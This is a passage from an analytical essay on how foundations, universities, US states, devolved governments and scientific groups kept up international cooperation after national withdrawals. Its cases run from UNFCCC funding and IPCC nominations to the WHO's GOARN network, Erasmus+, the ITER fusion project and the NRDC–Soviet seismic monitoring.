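At $1.15 to the euro, Bloomberg's payment comes to about €10.5 million, more than the American contribution for the year, but it did not go toward that contribution. The secretariat put the money in its trust fund for supplementary activities, which takes voluntary donations, and the core accounts for the end of June still showed the whole American debt. Much the same seems to have happened the first time, when the United States ran up arrears under Trump despite Bloomberg's help. The Biden administration cleared them in 2024 with a single payment of $3.3 million.

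This is probably the right arrangement, because letting a foundation cancel a government's debt would make it cheaper for the government to leave or refuse to pay. As things stand, the secretariat gets the money and the government still owes its share. A future president can also pay off the debt as an early and fairly inexpensive sign of good faith.

The supplementary fund needs money more than the core budget does. The secretariat reported its core budget for 2024 and 2025 as fully funded, even though the United States owed nearly €7 million at the end of 2025. The supplementary fund had received only 60 per cent of the €215.6 million its projects required, according to the UNFCCC, and some projects had received nothing.

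The drawback is dependence on a few donors. The UNFCCC's *Trust Fund for Supplementary Activities* (2026) shows that by the end of August 2026 Bloomberg had given the supplementary fund more than Germany, Australia and Japan combined. Foundations, including the British Wellcome Trust, had supplied about half of the fund's income for the year. In 2025 donors other than governments provided about a third of the secretariat's voluntary funding, according to its *Voluntary contributions from Governments*.

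Foundations also choose what to pay for. By mid-May 2026, none had given to a separate UNFCCC fund that helps delegates from poorer countries attend the talks. The fund had received $51,680, all from Australia.

### The billions nobody replaced

The gap in climate finance for poorer countries is far larger. The Heinrich Böll Foundation (2025) contrasted the United States' cancellation of $4 billion for the Green Climate Fund with the continued pledges of countries that have no duty to provide climate finance. Bloomberg's payment for 2026 is 0.3 per cent of the cancelled $4 billion, and the Green Climate Fund is only one of the channels through which the United States used to pay.

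The promise to fulfil America's commitments therefore holds only for the small ones. A single rich donor can cover a secretariat's dues because they pay for offices, staff and meetings. Climate finance pays for things like power grids and sea walls, and it normally comes from taxpayers. American states also collect taxes, but they are already struggling to replace federal climate subsidies at home, and a governor would find it hard to explain why the money should go abroad first.

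This limits how much credit the unofficial delegations can earn. A developing country that supported the Paris Agreement partly in exchange for finance has lost some of what it was promised, and having more Americans at the conference does not make up for that, even if they are sincere.

### Nominating scientists

An IPCC rule made substitution much easier by letting observer organisations, as well as governments, nominate authors for its reports. The panel's elected bureau then selects the authors. In the United States, the State Department normally ran the nominations, but it stopped in February 2025. At about the same time, the administration pulled out of an IPCC meeting in China. It also ordered federal scientists to stop work on the panel's assessments, according to a report cited in *IPCC's seventh assessment has record-high representation from global south* (Tandon, 2025).

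The deadline for nominations was in mid-April. Ten American universities and research institutions that already had observer status, among them Princeton, Yale and Rutgers, formed the U.S. Academic Alliance for the IPCC in March. The American Geophysical Union (AGU), a scientific society, hosts it. The two opened a web portal on 20 March through which researchers could put themselves forward, as the society announced in *New US Academic Alliance for the IPCC opens critical nomination access* (2025). They had less than a month, and they sent in more than 280 names. (AGU's *USAA-IPCC Calls for Experts* gives both 282 and 284.)

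How many Americans the panel then chose depends on who does the counting:

- Carbon Brief's figure of 55, which Tandon compiled by the country where authors work, is out of more than 660. The equivalent figure for the previous round was 74 out of 721.
- Inside Climate News' *Despite Lack of Federal Support, US Scientists Continue Work* gives 46 American authors from the panel's own records, compared with 210 two rounds ago.
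- The alliance said in January 2026 that more than 70 US citizens and US-based experts were serving. Its total also covers review editors and committee members.

Pamela McElwee of Rutgers, who chairs the alliance, told Inside Climate News that the number of American scientists was as high as in the previous round. But by Tandon's count it fell by a quarter, and the American share of authors fell from about 10 to 8 per cent. Some of this decline would have happened anyway, because American numbers had been falling for a decade and the panel was deliberately choosing more authors from developing countries. The alliance may not have matched a normal federal process, but without it the drop would almost certainly have been much larger.

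It could not replace the government's own scientists. The federal National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration had eight authors in the previous round and has one in this round, whose entry lists a retirement date of April 2025. A university can nominate a federal employee but can't give them the time or permission to take part.

The alliance has since become a more permanent stand-in for the government. In December 2025 it nominated 33 experts for a report on methods of counting carbon removal. Katherine Calvin, NASA's former chief scientist, was still co-chairing the working group on cutting emissions in the summer of 2025, and Jim Skea, the panel's chair, said he saw "no route" to her leaving.

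The government's announcement in January 2026 that it would leave the IPCC changed little for these authors, who serve as individuals, but withdrawal means American officials lose their part in negotiating the summaries for policymakers. Daniele Visioni of Cornell, an IPCC author, told Inside Climate News in *What Top Climate Scientists Think of Trump’s Treaty Withdrawals* that the administration was only depriving itself of influence over the reports. Visioni saw some benefit in this, since American officials could no longer press for wording that favoured fossil fuels. Libby Jewett, another author, regretted that the country would have less say.

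IPCC authors can do little about decisions that belong to governments, as the panel's meeting in Addis Ababa in October 2026 showed. Countries failed for the sixth time to agree when to publish the next reports. They also failed to agree on a budget, which left the panel in a "serious funding crisis", Carbon Brief reported. India, Kenya, Russia and Saudi Arabia were among those that wanted some of the reports to come out after the UN's 2028 review of climate action. American scientists are writing parts of those reports, but when the talks broke down, their alliance could only publish a statement encouraging governments to keep trying.

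### Whose voice is it?

Critics can fairly object that these delegations speak for the Democratic Party rather than for the United States. All 18 lawmakers in Antalya were Democrats, as were the three governors Luby names and the best-known former officials. Newsom's office used its press releases to attack Trump. Democrats had just won the midterms by a wide margin, but New Vision attributed the result largely to energy prices and the war with Iran, so it is weak evidence that voters support the Paris Agreement.

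An official delegation is also partisan, because it carries out the policy of whichever party won the last presidential election, but it has legal authority to commit people who voted for the other side. The lawmakers had no such authority. Their promise of a return in 2029 was a forecast that their party would win the 2028 presidential election, and foreign governments can discount it accordingly. The Florida congresswoman Kathy Castor conceded that many allies no longer find the country predictable or dependable. A one-party delegation reinforces that impression, because if America returns under one party, it may well leave again under the other.

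The objection is much weaker against people who don't claim to speak for the country. California's memorandum with Portugal commits only California, whose voters elected its governor. A Princeton oceanographer who writes part of an IPCC chapter doesn't represent anyone, and a foundation's donation doesn't change the result of a national election.

But if Republicans come to see attending a COP as something Democrats do, a future Republican president will find it harder to stay in an agreement, even if willing. Organisers who want their work to outlast the next election should probably put more effort into finding Republicans like the governors who joined the U.S. Climate Alliance in 2017, and give fewer speaking slots to possible presidential candidates.

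## Joining in one's own name: US states in a WHO network, Scotland and Wales outside Erasmus+

A governor attends a COP as a guest of the parties, but some international bodies admit part of a country as a member in its own right, even after the national government has left. California joined a network of the World Health Organization (WHO), the UN's health agency, in January 2026, the day after the United States left the WHO. Five years earlier, Scotland and Wales had tried to stay in Erasmus+, the EU's programme for educational exchanges, after the UK government gave it up. They ran their own schools and universities, and about 145 members of the European Parliament backed them, but they failed. The entry rules for the WHO network and Erasmus+ explain most of the difference.

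### California joins an outbreak network

The Trump administration holds that the US exit from the WHO took effect on 22 January 2026. According to Just Security's *Has the U.S. Actually Withdrawn from the World Health Organization?*, the country cannot legally leave until it pays its dues. In May the WHO's members moved to suspend the US vote over the debt (Health Policy Watch, *World Health Assembly to Suspend USA’s Voting Rights, Retains Iran’s*). On 23 January, the day after the declared exit, Governor Newsom announced that California had become the first state to join the Global Outbreak Alert and Response Network (GOARN) (Office of the Governor, *Governor Newsom meets with World Health Organization Director-General*, 2026).

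The WHO has coordinated GOARN since 2000 to help countries detect and contain outbreaks. Its members are institutions, such as national health agencies, laboratories, universities, aid organisations and UN bodies. Maria Van Kerkhove, who runs the WHO's work on epidemic threats, said in February that the network had over 360 members and invited anyone interested to apply, as Cullinan reported in *WHO Welcomes US States to its Global Disease Outbreaks Network* (2026). According to GOARN, a steering committee of 21 member institutions approves new members. A state health department therefore applies to other health institutions, and GOARN describes no role for the applicant's national government in the process.

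Several American institutions already belonged to the WHO network, including Tulane University's public health school and university medical centres in Nebraska and Texas. According to States Newsroom's *3 states and New York City join global disease response network* (2026), state health departments had never joined because the federal government took part and passed on what it learned. They started to apply once the federal government stopped.

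| Date in 2026 | New member |
|---|---|
| 23 January | California |
| 3 February | Illinois |
| 5 February | New York City |
| 10 February | New York State |
| March | Colorado |
| 1 April | Washington |
| 8 April | Hawaii |

Most of these dates are when governors or health departments announced that their state was joining the network. They come from the Illinois Department of Public Health's *Illinois Joins the World Health Organization’s Global Outbreak Alert and Response Network* (2026), the Hawaiʻi Department of Health's *DOH Joins Global Outbreak Alert and Response Network* (2026), WSNA's *Washington joins World Health Organization’s Global Outbreak Alert and Response Network* (2026) and Cullinan's report. Colorado's date is the month the network accepted it, according to Lattof's briefing for the state's legislators, *Colorado's Involvement in National and Global Public Health Networks*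 (2026).

Wisconsin may also join. The governor's office said in February that Tony Evers would sign an executive order to join within weeks (*Gov. Evers Announces Wisconsin to Join Growing Coalition of States*, 2026). But WSHA, Washington's hospital association, later counted Washington as the fifth state health department in the network, a count that excludes Wisconsin. All six states that joined had Democratic governors, so the network has the same partisan slant as the delegations to the climate talks.

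### What a member gets

Once a week, at five in the morning, someone from California's health department joins a WHO call about health emergencies around the world. Members of the network also receive regular outbreak updates and can use Epidemic Intelligence from Open Sources, a WHO platform that scans public sources for signs of new outbreaks. Erica Pan, the department's director, described these benefits in the NPR story *As the U.S. bids adieu to the World Health Organization* (Michigan Public, 2026). *Washington joins the World Health Organization’s Global Outbreak Alert and Response Network*, from the Office of the Governor of Washington, also lists training, exercises and support during an outbreak. Membership is free, according to the Daily Egyptian, a student newspaper in Illinois.

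The promised support may be weaker than it sounds. *Twenty-four years of response*, a study of the network's missions in the Western Pacific, describes a procedure in which the affected country or territory and the WHO assess the situation together. They then draft a request for particular specialists, which goes to a contact person at each member institution. In *Closing health workforce gaps for emergency response* (2026), the WHO likewise describes a workforce ready to go wherever its member states ask. A US state can presumably ask other members for advice, but a foreign team would be unlikely to come to Illinois without the federal government's agreement.

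A member also promises to help others. New York offered its laboratories and skilled staff. As Lattof told the legislators, Colorado's health department lacks the capacity to respond to outbreaks abroad, though it could give technical advice.

Joining a WHO network does not give a US state a seat at the WHO, where many meetings are open only to national governments. It also does not make the state a party to the International Health Regulations, the treaty on outbreaks that could cross borders. The regulations require each government to report such events to the WHO quickly and entitle it to confidential information about events elsewhere. The United States has rejected the 2024 amendments, but it remains a party to the regulations even after leaving the WHO, as *The Trump presidency*, an article on global health, points out. The federal government therefore still holds the legal right to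 the WHO's confidential warnings, and the State Department told NPR that it would not take part in regular WHO events.

Ali Khan, a former member of GOARN's steering committee, told States Newsroom that joining "doesn't substitute for the U.S. withdrawal" but lets states get information directly. California was already getting some of this information before it joined, because it had attended the weekly calls for several months. By then it had also given a presentation on how it handled bird flu.

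This supports the global health experts in Devex's *What’s behind US states joining WHO’s outbreak response system*, who saw the states' decision as symbolic but beneficial to both sides. Brett Schaefer of the American Enterprise Institute, a right-leaning think tank, told NPR that California's move might be a publicity stunt. But he also wanted the federal government to keep using the WHO's scanning platform, because it would be very hard to replicate. If he is right about the platform, California gained something useful from joining, whatever Newsom's motives were.

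Gavin Yamey, a professor of global health at Duke University, called the move smart but worried that officials in some states would get better information than those in others. This seems fixable, since a warning is easy to pass on. New York plans to share what it learns with nine other north-eastern states, and California hopes to work with states that stay out. Members of the Governors Public Health Alliance, which 15 governors founded in October 2025, also use an open outbreak-tracking service run from Boston University. A health department can probably get much of the foreign outbreak news it wants without joining any network.

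### The cruise ship outbreak

On 2 May 2026 the WHO learned of severe respiratory illness aboard the MV Hondius, a Dutch-flagged cruise ship in the Atlantic. The cause was Andes virus, the only hantavirus known to spread from person to person. By 8 May the WHO had counted eight cases, three of them fatal. Americans from several states had been on board.

Their home states needed to know who they were. By 9 May, the federal Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) had told California that three of its residents were among the passengers. The state's advisory to doctors, *Hantavirus Outbreak Among Passengers on Cruise Ship* (California Department of Public Health, 2026), credits the WHO with the case count and does not mention GOARN. California's laboratory could test for the virus but had to send samples to the CDC for antibody tests.

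Three of the passengers were New York residents. The state and the city had both announced three months earlier that they were joining the network, and the state expected membership to give it earlier access to outbreak intelligence (Axios, *New York joins WHO network after Trump pulls U.S. from UN agency*, 2026). Yet New York "heard about this in a press release", said Lori Tremmel Freeman, head of the national association of county and city health officials (Axios, *Hantavirus response raises readiness concerns*, 2026).

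States outside the network do not seem to have done any worse. The Texas health department told NOTUS that it was in contact with the CDC several times a day, and Arizona's reported that the CDC had briefed the affected states. The CDC also alerted the state epidemiologists' association (CSTE) on 5 May. CSTE then brought federal and state officials together more than a dozen times, according to its *Ongoing and Recent Responses*.

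The WHO did release an alert four days before the CDC sent its own health advisory, but a state could presumably read that alert without belonging to GOARN.

One outbreak is weak evidence, and this one was a poor test of the network because governments usually settle passenger lists and repatriation flights with each other. GOARN would probably be more useful if an unusual pneumonia were spreading in a foreign city and American hospitals learned of it a few days early through a remark on the weekly call. That hope is reasonable, but the hantavirus outbreak doesn't support it. The states hardly needed the network when the CDC did its job, and GOARN did not make up for the CDC's delay in telling New York which of its residents were on the ship.

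### Scotland and Wales try to stay in Erasmus+

Erasmus+ pays for students, apprentices, school pupils and teachers to spend time abroad, and for joint projects between their institutions. The UK government decided to leave the programme in December 2020, when it concluded its trade agreement with the EU. Ministers objected mainly to the cost, as they expected the UK to pay in nearly £2 billion more than it got back over seven years.

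Education is devolved in the UK, so the Scottish and Welsh governments run their own schools and universities, but the UK government conducts foreign relations. Early in 2021 both devolved governments asked whether they could stay in Erasmus+ without England. Members of the European Parliament who supported them wrote to the European Commission, which runs the programme. The Commission answered that the UK could associate "as a whole, or not at all".

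Countries outside the EU can participate fully in Erasmus+ only through association, which for a country like the UK means an international agreement. The EU's regulation on the programme requires the agreement to strike a fair balance between what the country pays and what it receives, and to let the EU check how the money is spent. The country must also take on the duties the regulation gives member states, such as supervising a national agency that hands out the grants. Scotland could have set up an agency and could probably have found the money, but it had no power to sign the agreement.

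The EU sometimes deals with part of a state. The Faroe Islands, a self-governing part of Denmark that lies outside the EU, are associated with the EU's research programme under their own name. Danish law allows the Faroese government to make international agreements on matters it runs itself. Scotland and Wales had no such permission, and the UK government, which could have tried to arrange it, had just decided to leave Erasmus+.

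### Ways round the refusal

The Irish government promised to pay for students in Northern Ireland to keep taking part in Erasmus+, at an estimated cost of about €2.1 million a year. Under the plan, a student at a university in Belfast would register temporarily with an Irish institution and go abroad as one of its students. This worked around the entry rule because Ireland is in the EU and its universities are full participants. Ireland also had strong political reasons to keep the two parts of the island close, whereas no EU country had a comparable reason to pay for students in Scotland or Wales.

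Wales built its own scheme, Taith, which started in 2022. The Welsh government set aside £65 million for the first four years and aimed to send 15,000 people abroad and bring 10,000 to Wales. That is £2,600 per participant, or about £5 a year for each inhabitant of Wales. Taith pays for visitors as well as people going abroad, whereas the UK government's replacement for Erasmus+, the Turing Scheme, pays only for people going abroad. Funding visitors matters because a foreign university is more likely to keep accepting Welsh students if it can send some of its own. Scotland also promised a scheme but had run little more than pilots by the time the UK agreed to return to Erasmus+.

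Taith can fund exchanges anywhere in the world, which is an advantage over Erasmus+. But it lacks the common rules on tuition fees and academic credit that Erasmus+ universities accept, so Welsh institutions have to settle more of these terms with each partner. Wales also has no say in how the EU spends its much larger budget. Some Erasmus+ money still reached the UK, because European universities may spend up to a fifth of their main student exchange grants on sending people to countries outside the programme. This helped those universities' students, but not Welsh students who wanted to go to a country such as Spain.

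In December 2025 the UK and the EU agreed that the whole UK would rejoin Erasmus+ in 2027. The UK will pay about £570 million, or roughly £8 per person, though British institutions will get some of that back in grants. The British government described this as a 30 per cent discount on the standard terms and expected more than 100,000 people to benefit. The agreement lasts one year because the current programme ends in 2027, and the UK will need new terms to stay longer.

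The substitute schemes probably had little to do with the UK's return to Erasmus+. A Labour government that wanted better relations with the EU came to power in 2024, the EU wanted more exchanges of young people, and the discount partly answered the objection about cost. Scottish and Welsh ministers had argued for rejoining, but the UK government negotiated the deal. The Turing Scheme may even have made a return slightly less likely, since it let ministers say that Erasmus+ had been replaced rather than lost.

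Taith might still make the return go better. Welsh colleges and schools that kept their European partners should find it easier to fill exchange places in the first year. If so, Wales should win more than its share of the grants in 2027, particularly for exchanges that bring people to Wales. Only one year is guaranteed, so weak demand at the start would make it harder to justify paying for a longer stay.

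### Why the two requests ended differently

Entry rules can differ even within one organisation. In October 2026 the WHO invited applications to GO-ArboNet, its network on viruses carried by insects and ticks. Membership is open to other networks but not to single laboratories, so a state's public health laboratory could not join alone. The WHO's *Call for Expressions of Interest* (2026) also requires applicants to respect the organisation's "intergovernmental nature" and the authority of its member states.

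Article 8 of the WHO's constitution lets territories that do not conduct their own foreign relations become associate members, as Georgetown Law's *Taiwan and the World Health Organization* explains. But the government responsible for their foreign relations has to apply for them. California would need the Trump administration to apply on its behalf, which rules out associate membership for states that want to keep participating after the federal government withdraws.

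The kind of benefit does not explain why the Commission refused when GOARN could admit California, because outbreak alerts and exchange grants can both go to some places and not others. California can receive an alert without Texas receiving it too. The EU already pays exchange grants to particular institutions, and the Irish plan could help a student in Belfast without helping one in Liverpool. The kind of benefit matters more for the International Health Regulations, because California cannot promise other governments that the United States will report an outbreak in Florida.

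Cost explains rather more of the difference. GOARN can add a member for little more than the cost of a login and some training, and it loses little if the member proves useless. (The states do nothing for the WHO's finances, and the United States owed it at least $133 million in January, by Just Security's count.) An Erasmus+ member pays in a large sum and has a claim on a shared fund, so the EU needs somebody it can hold to account if money goes missing. That is a fair reason to insist on a binding agreement, but not obviously a reason to refuse one with a solvent Scottish government if London had consented.

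International organisations also have to avoid offending the governments that fund them. The WHO had little reason to worry about offending Washington, which had already left and stopped paying. It is cautious towards governments that remain members. Taiwan, for example, has a capable health system but remains outside the WHO because China objects. The federal health department responded to California by saying that "States do not set U.S. foreign policy". A law professor told the Daily Egyptian that Illinois was only agreeing to attend meetings and share information, which is not a treaty. A national government that still belonged to the WHO and paid its dues might well object more forcefully, and the WHO would have more reason to listen.

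The EU was in a more delicate position in early 2021. It had just concluded a trade agreement with the UK that the European Parliament had yet to approve. A separate deal with Scotland, whose government wanted independence, would have looked like taking sides, and Spain, which has separatists in Catalonia, would probably have disliked the precedent. These worries may have made the Commission less willing to look for an exception, but the rule alone was enough for it to refuse.

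Timing helped the American states as well. GOARN had been admitting institutions for 25 years before any state needed to join, so California could use an existing application process. Scotland and Wales, by contrast, asked the EU for an exception within weeks of the UK's decision to leave Erasmus+, when the Commission had little reason to reopen the question.

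## Laboratories and academies that kept working together

The American states in the WHO's outbreak network mostly receive information. Laboratories and scientific academies can contribute more, but they depend more on governments for money and permission.

American fusion physicists regained a role in international research after Congress took the country out of ITER in 1998. In the 1980s an American campaign group and the Soviet Academy of Sciences set up earthquake sensors around the main Soviet nuclear test site, although the Reagan administration opposed the test ban that the sensors would have helped verify. American and Russian nuclear weapons laboratories later cooperated for two decades, until their governments stopped them.

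### Fusion after the exit from ITER

The American fusion budget fell from $365 million in 1995 to $225 million in 1997. Congress then ordered the country to leave ITER once the design work was complete, according to a letter to the Energy Department from the National Research Council (2002), part of the US national academies. For 1999 Congress provided $12.2 million to finish the remaining research and close down the work. It also told the department not to extend the ITER agreement without written consent from the responsible committees in both chambers. That instruction had no legal force, but the American Institute of Physics warned in *DOE FY99 Appropriations* (1998) that it is not usually wise for departments to ignore one.

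When the United States left ITER, American physicists lost their share in the reactor and also had to leave ITER's expert groups. These groups had become an important place for the world's fusion programmes to pool their results on tokamaks, doughnut-shaped machines that hold very hot gas in place with magnets. From 1999 the Americans attended "Preparatory Meetings", which covered the general science but left out work specific to ITER, according to *International Tokamak Activity Initiated* (2001).

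All sides wanted a broader framework. H. Ninomiya, of Japan's atomic energy research institute, prompted the EU, Japan, Russia and the United States to discuss a new one, and in 2001 they started the International Tokamak Physics Activity (ITPA). Its purpose was to develop the physics of burning plasmas, which no experiment had yet produced. These are hot gases that get most of their heat from their own fusion reactions.

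The ITPA had a small and cheap structure, which its first chairman set out in Campbell, in *Start of the International Tokamak Physics Activity*. A coordinating committee oversaw seven topical groups, and each of the four participants could name up to five scientists to each group. The groups dealt with:

- measuring instruments
- the edge of the plasma
- the exhaust system
- instabilities and their control
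- data and models of how well different machines hold their heat
- how heat and particles move through the plasma
- heating the plasma and keeping it in a steady state

The United States therefore had at most 35 official seats in the groups, but other American scientists could attend. The groups met about twice a year and charged no fee. The host supplied the rooms and the internet connection.

This required no new treaty, because the United States took part under agreements it already had with Japan, Russia and the EU. It also required no separate budget, because the Energy Department paid for the scientists' time as part of its ordinary fusion research. Some physicists had taken the label "voluntary" to mean that the work lay outside their official duties, but N. Anne Davies, who ran the department's fusion programme, explained that it meant only that no agreement fixed how much each party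 had to contribute.

The arrangement brought the Americans close to ITER, the project their government had left. Group meetings could now discuss the project. Davies told the department's fusion advisory committee that members would also have access to ITER's databases, according to the committee's minutes (FESAC 2001). Americans chaired two of the seven groups, and in both the co-chair came from ITER's design team.

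Voluntary contributions are hard to plan around, particularly when an experiment needs time on several countries' machines. In November 2002, two months before the United States announced its return to ITER, the ITPA's leaders and the heads of tokamak programmes met at MIT to devise a procedure for planning joint experiments. According to *International Tokamak Physics Activity (ITPA)* (Stambaugh, 2006), the topical groups proposed experiments each autumn, and the heads of the machines marked each one red for a commitment, green for a probable yes or blue for a probable no. Nobody could enforce a commitment, but the groups also reported on the previous year's experiments, so a laboratory that broke one would presumably have faced complaints.

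The Americans still had no say over the reactor itself. In November 2001, Canada, the EU, Japan and Russia met in Toronto to begin formal talks on building it, and *ITER Parties Start Negotiations* (2001) noted that the United States was not taking part. Canada, Europe and Japan were all offering sites, and no topical group could influence the choice among them.

### What brought the United States back

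The US return to ITER took about two years from the first news of a cheaper design. The dates below come from Campbell, FESAC, the National Research Council, Times Higher Education (2002), *2002 Fusion Summer Study Concluded* (2002), Physics Today's *US Plans to Rejoin ITER Collaboration* (2003) and Drew (2003), in *Second Meeting of the ITER Preparatory Committee*.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| February 2001 | ITER's remaining members are completing a design at about half the old cost |
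| September 2001 | The ITPA's coordinating committee meets for the first time |
| January 2002 | The president's science adviser reveals that the US is reviewing its position on ITER |
| July 2002 | More than 280 researchers finish a two-week study at Snowmass, Colorado |
| September 2002 | The Energy Department's advisory committee supports rejoining ITER |
| 20 December 2002 | The National Research Council recommends entering the negotiations |
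| 30 January 2003 | President George W. Bush announces the return |
| September 2003 | The US takes its seat on ITER's preparatory committee |

Researchers at Snowmass compared ITER with two other proposals, FIRE and Ignitor, and the advisory committee's panel based its advice largely on their assessment, as its report, FESAC (2002), acknowledged. Raymond Orbach, head of the department's Office of Science, told the committee that the Snowmass study and the panel's report provided concrete evidence to take to Congress, according to the minutes in FESAC (2002). Orbach also asked the National Research Council for a quick recommendation to use within the administration and in Congress, Physics Today reported. The council delivered it within about three months. It said the United States should insist on access to all of ITER's data, the right to propose and carry out experiments, and a part in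 making the high-technology components.

The ITPA's contribution to this is less certain. Davies expected it to inform the Snowmass study, particularly by giving American physicists access to the physics behind ITER's design. But Davies said this nine months before the study, while urging physicists to take part in the ITPA. Snowmass also had more than 30 foreign participants, who could presumably have explained the new design in person.

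The United States may instead have rejoined ITER because it had become cheaper. It left when the estimate was $10 billion, and the Bush administration considered the new figure of $5 billion reasonable. The administration expected to pay about a tenth of the construction cost, or $500 million over eight years. In 1998 the United States had also complained about project management, according to AIP's *Abraham Announces U.S. Will Rejoin ITER* (2003).

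The lower price can't be the whole explanation, because Davies was already describing it in February 2001, when the other members also wanted the United States back. Over the next two years, the scientists agreed on what they wanted, and Orbach pushed hard for it. The administration also came to see fusion as a possible source of hydrogen for a new kind of car, which suited its politics. The National Research Council also gave scientific reasons. Physicists understood plasma turbulence much better than before, and the new design required less extrapolation from existing machines.

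China and South Korea provide a rough test of whether the ITPA mattered. Neither was among its four founders, yet both entered the ITER negotiations in the same year as the United States, so a country evidently did not need years of work in the topical groups to join the talks. The lower price probably made the American return possible, and the scientists' agreement made it easier to defend in Congress. The ITPA may have helped the scientists agree sooner, but the United States would probably have returned without it.

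Physics meetings did little to preserve American engineering. The National Research Council warned that the country had nearly eliminated its fusion technology programme, and that many of the technical steps needed before construction had taken place abroad. American engineers also came back to a design that others had changed in their absence. In the 1990s they had helped to build a model of the reactor's central magnet, but the new version used a different winding and needed more research, as Sauthoff (2005), in *U.S. Contributions to ITER*, explained. By then the administration was asking Congress for $1.122 billion for the American share, more than twice the figure of 2003. (The new sum included research, staff and a reserve for overruns, so the two are not strictly comparable.)

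The ITPA later moved under the auspices of ITER. It now covers engineering too, and its participants are ITER's members, according to ITER's *International Tokamak Physics and Engineering Activity (ITPEA)*. The ITPA had let American physicists work with ITER's staff from outside the project, but because it is now a framework for members, they could not count on using the same route if the United States left ITER again.

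### Seismometers around the Soviet test site

The Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974 limits American and Soviet underground nuclear explosions to 150 kilotons, about ten times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb. Both countries said they were observing it, but the US Senate did not approve it until 1990. The Reagan administration accused the Soviet Union of "likely" violations and argued that seismology, the usual way of measuring distant explosions, was not accurate enough to check compliance. The Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, wanted a complete test ban and had suspended Soviet tests in 1985.

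On 22 May 1986 the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an American environmental group, proposed that it and the Soviet Academy of Sciences jointly staff monitoring stations around each country's main test site. Evgeny Velikhov, the academy's vice president, obtained the Soviet government's approval, and the two organisations signed an agreement on 28 May. Cochran (1987), in *The NRDC/Soviet Academy of Sciences Joint Nuclear Test Ban Verification Project*, praised the Soviet scientists' political courage. They may well have needed courage, but the project also suited Gorbachev's policy, which probably explains why approval came so quickly.

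Private donors paid for the American side. NRDC raised about $1 million in three weeks and expected to spend $2.4 million in the first year. Scripps, an oceanographic institute of the University of California, lent most of the first instruments, while the Soviet side built the vaults and housing. The first station opened at Karkaralinsk on 9 July. By the end of August there were three, each about 200 kilometres from the test site near Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan.

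NRDC still needed an export licence for the equipment, which it received in little more than a week. Approval was not guaranteed. In 1979 the United States had proposed an American station in the Russian city of Obninsk, and the Soviet government had accepted. Washington then decided that it could not supply the seismograph because of the export controls it had imposed after the Soviet intervention in Afghanistan. *The Politics of Verification* (van der Vink and Paine, 1993), a history of the dispute, describes the episode.

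### What the stations could measure

Seismologists estimate an explosion's yield *q*, in kilotons, from its magnitude *M* with a formula of the form *M* = *A* + *B* log *q* + *b*. The constants *A* and *B* come from past explosions of known size, and *b* corrects for the rock under the test site. Hot rock deep under Nevada weakens the waves from American tests. Kazakhstan has no such layer, so a Soviet explosion there registers a higher magnitude than an American one of the same size in Nevada. Leaving out *b* inflates the estimated yield by a factor of 10 to the power *b*/*B*. In 1965 the Nevada formula gave an estimate of 300 kilotons for an 80-kiloton American explosion in Alaska, where the waves also travel well.

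In 1977 a US government review panel accepted that Soviet tests needed such a correction, but it recommended only about half the amount the data suggested. Van der Vink and Paine blame this shortfall for the repeated accusations of Soviet cheating.

With the Kazakh stations, scientists could measure the correction directly. A seismic wave loses as much strength travelling from Nevada to Kazakhstan as it does in the other direction, and the US government knew the yields of its own tests. Scientists could therefore use American explosions recorded in Kazakhstan to calibrate the estimates of Soviet explosions recorded in Nevada.

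Stations inside the Soviet Union could also pick up kinds of waves that are weak at long range. If each of *Z* independent methods of estimating a bomb's yield is accurate to within a factor of two, combining them reduces the factor to 2 to the power 1/√*Z*, or about 1.6 for two methods and 1.5 for three. The administration preferred CORRTEX, a cable in a hole beside the bomb that measures the speed of the shock wave, and credited it with a factor of 1.3. CORRTEX must be set up at the site before the explosion, so it cannot detect a secret test.

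In April 1987 Cochran reported that the project's early data were consistent with Soviet compliance. The data also fitted the assumptions behind a proposed 40-station network that could monitor a ban on all but very small tests. The findings were preliminary, and Charles Archambeau, who ran the project's seismic research, was one of the network's proposers. Later evidence supported the general case for using seismology to monitor tests. After a Soviet journal published the yields of some past tests, van der Vink and Paine compared four of them with readings from Norway, and all four agreed to within 30 per cent. But those readings were taken outside the Soviet Union, so measuring large tests did not strictly require stations inside the country.

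### Restrictions on both sides

The Soviet government did not let the stations record its nuclear tests, which resumed when Gorbachev's moratorium ended in February 1987. A few days before each test, a military official flew to each station to shut down and seal the instruments. The stations could not restart until an official returned, and delays in getting the team back kept them out of action about half the time in the first weeks. Cochran argued that this need not spoil the project, whose main purpose was to show how to detect secret tests. The shutdowns had the unexpected benefit of giving NRDC advance notice of Soviet tests, which the Soviet Union had not previously announced.

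The American government restricted people rather than instruments. It delayed visas for five Soviet seismologists coming to choose sites around the Nevada test site, then said they could see the sites only if they first watched a nuclear explosion and a CORRTEX demonstration. This would have helped the administration promote CORRTEX, and the Soviet side refused. The seismologists got seven days in the country and chose the sites from slides, rock samples and maps while in La Jolla, California. Cochran complained that American scientists had more freedom to do research in the Soviet Union than their Soviet colleagues did in the United States.

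The administration was divided over the project. Richard Perle, an assistant secretary of defense, criticised it publicly, but NRDC's *Nuclear Test Ban Verification Project Status Report* (1986) mentions quiet encouragement and assistance from within the executive branch. NRDC was willing to hand the project over to the government.

### How much the project changed

On 8 August 1986, about a month after the first station opened, the House of Representatives voted to cut off funding for all but the smallest nuclear tests for a year. NRDC claimed the vote as an early political success, attributing it to moderates such as Les Aspin, who saw the project as a possible sign that Soviet attitudes to verification had changed. That is plausible, but Gorbachev's moratorium was a year old by then and may have impressed them just as much. House and Senate negotiators dropped the measure that autumn.

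The project did not change the administration's mind. In July 1987 members of Congress proposed that the US Geological Survey install 12 stations in the Soviet Union, in effect taking over NRDC's work. The White House rejected the idea while complaining that seismologists had no hard data on Soviet explosions. Van der Vink and Paine conclude that officials who opposed a test ban successfully used the argument about verification to delay it.

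The project's clearest success was showing that the Soviet government would accept foreign stations. NRDC's three stations were temporary, and in June 1987 NRDC and the academy agreed to move them elsewhere. IRIS, a consortium of American universities, used the Soviet government's new willingness to negotiate its own agreement with the academy, and the two set up a joint programme in April 1988. The Geological Survey took part, only months after the White House had refused the Survey a similar role. By 1993 the programme had 11 stations in the former Soviet Union and was installing seven more, and a comparable number in the United States were sending data to Russia.

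Van der Vink worked for IRIS and Paine for NRDC, so neither was a neutral judge of the project. But the later stations do exist, and it is hard to see who else would have tested Soviet willingness in 1986. A campaign group could take that risk because a refusal would have done it little harm.

### The weapons laboratories

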